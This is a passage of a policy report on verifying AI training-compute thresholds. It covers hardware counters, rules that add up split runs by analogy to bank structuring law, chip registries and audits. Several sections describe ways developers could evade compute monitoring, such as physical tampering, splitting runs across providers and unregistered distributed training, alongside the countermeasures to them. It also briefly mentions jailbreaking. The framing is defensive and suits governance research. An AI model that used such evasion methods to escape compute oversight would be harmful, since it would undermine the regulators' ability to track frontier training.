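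This assumes that the same chips stay together, which is a poor assumption for reconfigurable hardware. On TPU v4, 128 chips make up two cubes. At Google's reported failure rate, a machine in one of those cubes would fail about every 39 days, and the replacement cube wouldn't be on the approved list. The group would have to wait for a repair, or someone would have to authorise the change.

Approving the whole pod as one group would avoid the paperwork, but 9,216 of the sample run's accelerators could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. Low-communication training weakens the limit further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits imposed by outside equipment as near-term.

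An auditor could instead check how the chips were connected, without fixing the groups in advance. Shavit considers exempting chips whose connections make large-scale training impossible, but leaves it to others to work out how to confirm past connections. Petrie and colleagues want guarantee processors to be able to verify how a set of devices is configured, which might solve this problem. Without such processors, an inspector who arrives after the mirrors have moved must rely on the operator's account of the earlier arrangement.

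### Cost, secrecy, tampering and old chips

Global verification could be expensive. Shavit estimates that monitoring ten million chips for runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips.

Snapshots can also slow a job, because the other chips may have to wait while one of them pauses. If each of the sample run's 8,192 chips provided a snapshot every ten days, the run would pause about 820 times a day. If each pause stopped the whole job for a second, the run would lose about 1% of its time. That seems tolerable, but longer pauses would quickly become a serious objection.

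Companies and governments will also worry about secrecy. Hashes and simplified receipts reveal much less than logs do, but an auditor could guess the text behind a hash that covered only a few words, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens together. Secrecy is harder to protect with re-running, because the data and weights have to go to a facility that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can guard.

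Tampering is the strongest objection to signatures and counters. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, but argues that most such attacks damage the chip, so random inspections would probably find some of the evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise argues for hardware that reveals tampering, since nobody can make tampering impossible. That standard is reasonable if inspectors can visit without much warning, but less reassuring for a purely remote check. Security researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older system for protecting code on ordinary processors.

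Better chip designs can't solve the problem of old chips. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary features, and governments might not be able to find them all. He expects these chips to matter less as newer ones become faster, but until then they limit how small a run the system can reliably detect. Network taps and power sensors could help sooner, because operators could add them to existing machines. If development of secure counters had begun in April 2026, they would reach widespread use between late 2031 and 2034 on the estimated timetable.

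## How could rules be written so that split allocations are added together?

Legislators could rewrite reporting rules years before secure counters reach most chips. Current laws already count a model's cumulative compute, so splitting the sample run into three jobs doesn't change its legal total. Narrower gaps remain. Two companies that train a model one after the other may each stay under California's threshold, a limit on cluster speed doesn't account for how long the cluster runs, and cloud providers generally have no duty to add up a customer's compute use. American banking law deals with a similar problem.

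### How banks add up cash

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to treat several transactions across its domestic branches as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, a bank that knows about both must report them.

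In 1986, Congress also made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The statute, *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (govinfo), covers anyone who structures a transaction for that purpose, tries to, or helps someone else do it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. According to the FFIEC, a council of American bank regulators, structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days.

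FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days to avoid a report. The bank doesn't add the deposits together, because they fall on different business days, but the customer is still guilty of structuring. The ban on structuring covers deposits spread over any number of days, but unlike the one-day aggregation rule, it requires proof of motive.

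A compute rule could have both kinds of clause, but it would have to rely mainly on aggregation. Operators constantly split training runs for innocent reasons, and under an aggregation clause the sample run totals 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP whatever the reason for the split.

The comparison with cash has limits, however.

| | Cash | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars, which a bank counts | FLOP, which someone estimates from chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation |
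| Period | One business day | The months it takes to train a model |
| What belongs in one total | All cash in, or all cash out, for the same person | Only work that went into the same model |
| Reuse | A deposit counts once | Several models can descend from one checkpoint |
| Who reports | The bank | The developer, under current laws |

Measuring the threshold in FLOP causes the most trouble. A bank clerk can see that $9,900 is less than $10,000, but a cloud provider required to report jobs over 10^25 FLOP might not know whether the sample run's third allocation qualified, because that depends on utilisation. A prosecutor would also find it hard to prove that the customer deliberately stopped just below the threshold if nobody could tell exactly when a job reached it.

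### Adding by model lineage

A law could define a model's training compute as all the compute used to produce its weights, including the compute used to produce any earlier weights that training started from, whoever did the work. If one company performed the first 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the larger run and another bought the checkpoint and finished it, the total would include both companies' compute.

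The law would also have to make someone responsible for the total. The simplest way is probably to require the seller to state how much compute went into the checkpoint. The buyer would then know from the start that about a week of its own training would take the model past 10^26 FLOP.

The main burden is record-keeping, especially for openly released models. Many existing checkpoints have no documented compute total, so the law would have to accept estimates based on the number of weights and training tokens. Small developers could reasonably object to being assigned a large total because they made a minor change to someone else's model.

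A minimum share would deal with that objection. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. The paper recommends counting fine-tuning above 15%. The cutoff should apply to all the fine-tuning together. If a regulator compared each round with the total before it, five rounds of 14% would all go uncounted, although together they would nearly double the model's compute.

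California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount instead. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A fixed amount is easier to apply because nobody needs to know the original model's total. But the test applied only to fine-tuning a model already over the threshold, so it didn't by itself cover two smaller stages that exceed the threshold only when combined.

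Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust the total for techniques that save compute. One is model expansion, enlarging a trained model and then training it further, which they estimate saves 20 to 76%. If a regulator raised the count to offset that saving, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would count as between 5 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold. For models that learn from an existing one, they suggest allowing for a saving of up to tenfold.

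They acknowledge that the experiments behind these estimates weren't designed to measure compute savings. The adjustments would also make the total much harder to audit, because auditors can use chip records to confirm how many operations took place but not how many a technique saved. It would be simpler to report the unadjusted sum and account for the savings when choosing the threshold.

### Adding over a developer and its affiliates

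Lineage determines which work to count, but a law may still hold no one responsible if three subsidiaries each do part of that work. California's test for large developers already includes affiliates' revenue, and a short amendment could extend the same wording to compute.

The harder problem is deciding which companies to treat as one. In FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), a bank asked whether to add together withdrawals by three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines and had the same main owner. FinCEN replied that common ownership alone wasn't enough. But it told the bank to treat these businesses as one because they drew on each other's accounts when one ran short and paid the staff of all three from a single account.

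A similar test for AI companies could be whether they share engineers or pay each other's cloud bills. A shared checkpoint would be stronger evidence because it would show that both companies' compute went into the same model. The phrase "by or on behalf of" is also worth borrowing because it would cover a contractor that trains a model for someone else.

Corporate groups would probably object that their subsidiaries operate separately, and a cloud company with a large stake in an AI developer might not want to share the developer's legal duties. The clause would also be too broad if it added up all the compute a group used. A company that trained 20 unrelated models with 10^24 FLOP each would have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but none of its models would be near the EU threshold. The rule therefore needs to use lineage to determine which training runs count as one model, and affiliation to determine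 who is responsible for that model.

### Counting chips that could be connected

A rule about clusters could count the largest set of chips that the operator could assign to one job without installing new equipment. Dividing a pod into small slices would then not change its reported size. An inspector could check that size by examining the building's equipment, without knowing how the mirrors in the optical switches had been set in the past.

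A definition that counts connected chips as one machine is hard to limit, because slower networks can join many pods and low-communication training can use the public internet. The definition therefore needs a minimum connection speed, but any minimum will leave out some chips that could train the same model. The definition would also cover many buildings where nobody trains anything large. A cloud company with thousands of small customers might reasonably object to registering as the operator of one very large machine.

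The law could let operators exclude chips that can't work together, using connection limits like those that Scher and Thiergart describe. Such limits are vulnerable to low-communication training. They also don't prevent successive training, because an isolated pod can train a model for a month and then transfer the checkpoint to another pod.

A broad cluster definition is better suited to deciding who must register and keep records than to deciding which models are subject to safety rules, because it measures the compute an operator could use rather than the compute any particular model received.

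### Lower reporting lines for cloud providers

Suppose the sample run's developer rents from three providers. If each has to report jobs over 10^25 FLOP, none of them reports anything, but all three do if the threshold is 10^24. The developer would have to split a run of this size across at least 17 accounts to keep every part below the lower threshold.

Providers could report accelerator-hours instead of FLOP, which would avoid much of the uncertainty about utilisation. They already record hours for billing, and a regulator could set a threshold for each type of chip based on its maximum speed in its fastest number format. For a chip with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, a threshold of 280,000 hours would catch essentially every job above 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it would also catch jobs of only 4 × 10^23 FLOP. This would mean more paperwork, but it would be clear when a report is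 due, and providers wouldn't have to recognise which jobs are training.

The reporting period would have to be far longer than the single day used for banks. A rolling period of 18 months would match the longest training time that Seferis and Fist expect developers to accept and would avoid splitting a run at the end of a calendar half-year.

Someone also has to receive all the reports. In another inquiry to FinCEN, a customer gave $7,000 to each of two money-transfer agents on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the licensed company they both represented knew about both transactions. Under the knowledge test, that company would seem to have to add them together. A cloud company whose data centres serve several resellers may be in the same position. Competing providers have no parent company that sees all their allocations, so a regulator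 would have to add them together.

Privacy groups have already objected to customer checks of this kind, and providers would bear most of the cost.

### Banning structuring outright

A rule could ban dividing training among jobs, accounts, providers or companies to avoid a reporting duty, and ban helping someone else do so. The ban would be most useful where aggregation fails. For example, two unrelated companies that planned a handover to stay under California's threshold would be breaking the law even if neither qualified as a frontier developer, and a broker who arranged the accounts would be breaking it too.

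The ban could also carry heavier penalties. According to National Law Review, California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document. At Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of the price of compute, the larger run would cost $110 million to $160 million, so the fine would add less than 1% to the cost.

Proving purpose would be hard. A developer might use three providers because no single one had enough chips, or because the third was cheaper. Investigators would probably need internal messages or a witness, since scheduler logs alone would rarely be enough. A badly worded ban could also punish developers for training smaller models, which is a legitimate way to stay under a threshold. Depositing $9,000 isn't structuring if that is all the cash someone has, and stopping for good at 9 × 10^24 FLOP shouldn't count as structuring either.

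Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports critics' worry that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where duties change abruptly at the threshold. A ban on structuring stops developers from avoiding those duties by splitting the same work into pieces, but it doesn't remove the cliff.

Banks must also report transactions they suspect are meant to avoid the rules, even when they don't have to add those transactions together. Cloud providers could have a similar duty. But a provider that can't see the customer's code has little basis for suspicion, so it might report nearly every large job to protect itself.

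### Registering chips

All these clauses assume that regulators know where the chips are. Rahman's modelling suggests that developers could exceed existing thresholds by distributing training across sites too small to be registered, though at extra cost.

No experiment has confirmed this at full scale. The model's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 groups of chips. Rahman extrapolates from these to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of groups. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind in the paper, used about a hundredth as much compute as the larger scenarios. Rahman considers the general finding robust but says the precise figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

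Several of the model's assumptions also favour the developer, including that it has enough fresh data and is willing to train for up to two years, although Rahman finds that six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds. The trained models could be better or worse than predicted.

Rahman then rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and other non-state groups, how well they would work against governments, and how much they would burden everyone else.

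| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limits on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
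| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These are one researcher's judgements, but the order is plausible. A registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip. Regrouping chips into different slices wouldn't affect the registry, because each chip would keep its single entry. Distributed training is also less efficient, so it needs more chips and is harder to do with unregistered ones alone.

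Location checks would time a chip's signed reply to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server's request puts the chip within 150 kilometres. Operators can add this feature to existing chips only if the chips already have suitable firmware, and Rahman warns that a developer could combine older, untracked chips with newer ones. Even a complete and accurate registry wouldn't show what the chips had trained.

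Whistleblower programmes would need no new hardware, and a run spread over many sites needs more staff, any of whom might report it. The American programme for securities fraud pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to violations of chip export controls, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for undeclared training.

Past and proposed cluster rules measure only speed, but memory determines how large a model a site can hold, so there is a case for limiting memory too. Rahman estimates that adding a memory limit would raise the cost of an undeclared model of 10^25 FLOP by about half. Evasion would still be possible, but it would require more sites, which would give inspectors and informants more chances to find one.

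### Regulating companies instead of counting

A more radical option is to rely less on compute counts. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold. The bill would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model.

The $100 million test works well against splitting, because a company's annual spending is the same whether it buys one allocation or three. The $5 million test is more vulnerable to splitting. At Clark's price, the whole sample run would cost $11 million to $16 million, but its second allocation would cost only about $2 million. Someone would still have to establish which bills belonged to the same model.

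A stronger argument for abandoning compute thresholds is that they pick out the wrong models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold, although government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can also get better results by using more compute when a model answers questions, which no method of adding up training allocations would count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that increasing this compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100.

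Company and capability tests also have gaps. A small company that buys a nearly finished checkpoint might spend too little to qualify under a company test. Capability tests often give results only after training, which is one reason to use compute thresholds, and a regulator has to know that a model exists before testing it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that governments could use several thresholds, with heavier duties at each level. Developers would then face a smaller increase in duties when they cross any one threshold.

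The best rule would probably combine a spending or revenue test, to determine which companies must keep and submit compute records, with a compute total, to determine which models need scrutiny. Regulators could also designate a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. A large developer would then gain much less by splitting a run, because it would have to keep records whatever the size of each part.

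Business groups have resisted broader coverage. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to the California Assembly. According to a later Assembly analysis, the legislature sought to address opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

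The last change makes the law harder to correct. LawAI expects any threshold to become too broad, too narrow or both as the technology changes. It warned that California would probably leave out a way to update its rules unless someone championed one. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the thresholds still fit, but the report can only recommend changes.

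### Who would audit the total?

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an annual audit of their models' risks and the measures taken to reduce them, according to Mondaq. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and give state officials the full report on request. OpenAI endorsed the law, so not all developers oppose audits.

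The audit duty applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a company that leaves out an allocation and reports a total below that threshold may never have an auditor to find the mistake. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every company above the revenue line to have its compute total audited, including companies that say they have no frontier model.

An early version of California's SB 53 required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that provision in response to opposition. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must register with the state from 2029, though a later executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not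 review their own earlier work, and they must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The laws cover audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which could well include its method for adding up compute.

Registration doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the two laws, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). An auditor who depends on a developer for future work may hesitate to demand a missing scheduler log.

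*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks the claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and colleagues say California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and they treat which companies to cover as one of the main choices still to make.

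Compute totals would be a sensible place to start, because an auditor can compare a developer's checkpoints with a provider's hours. A short amendment to SB 53 could require developers to report a total for each model, how it was calculated, and which allocations it includes.

In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that go further. They would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the legislature adopted them, an auditor could record each of the three allocations in a run like the sample as it happened, instead of reconstructing them from logs after the model's release.
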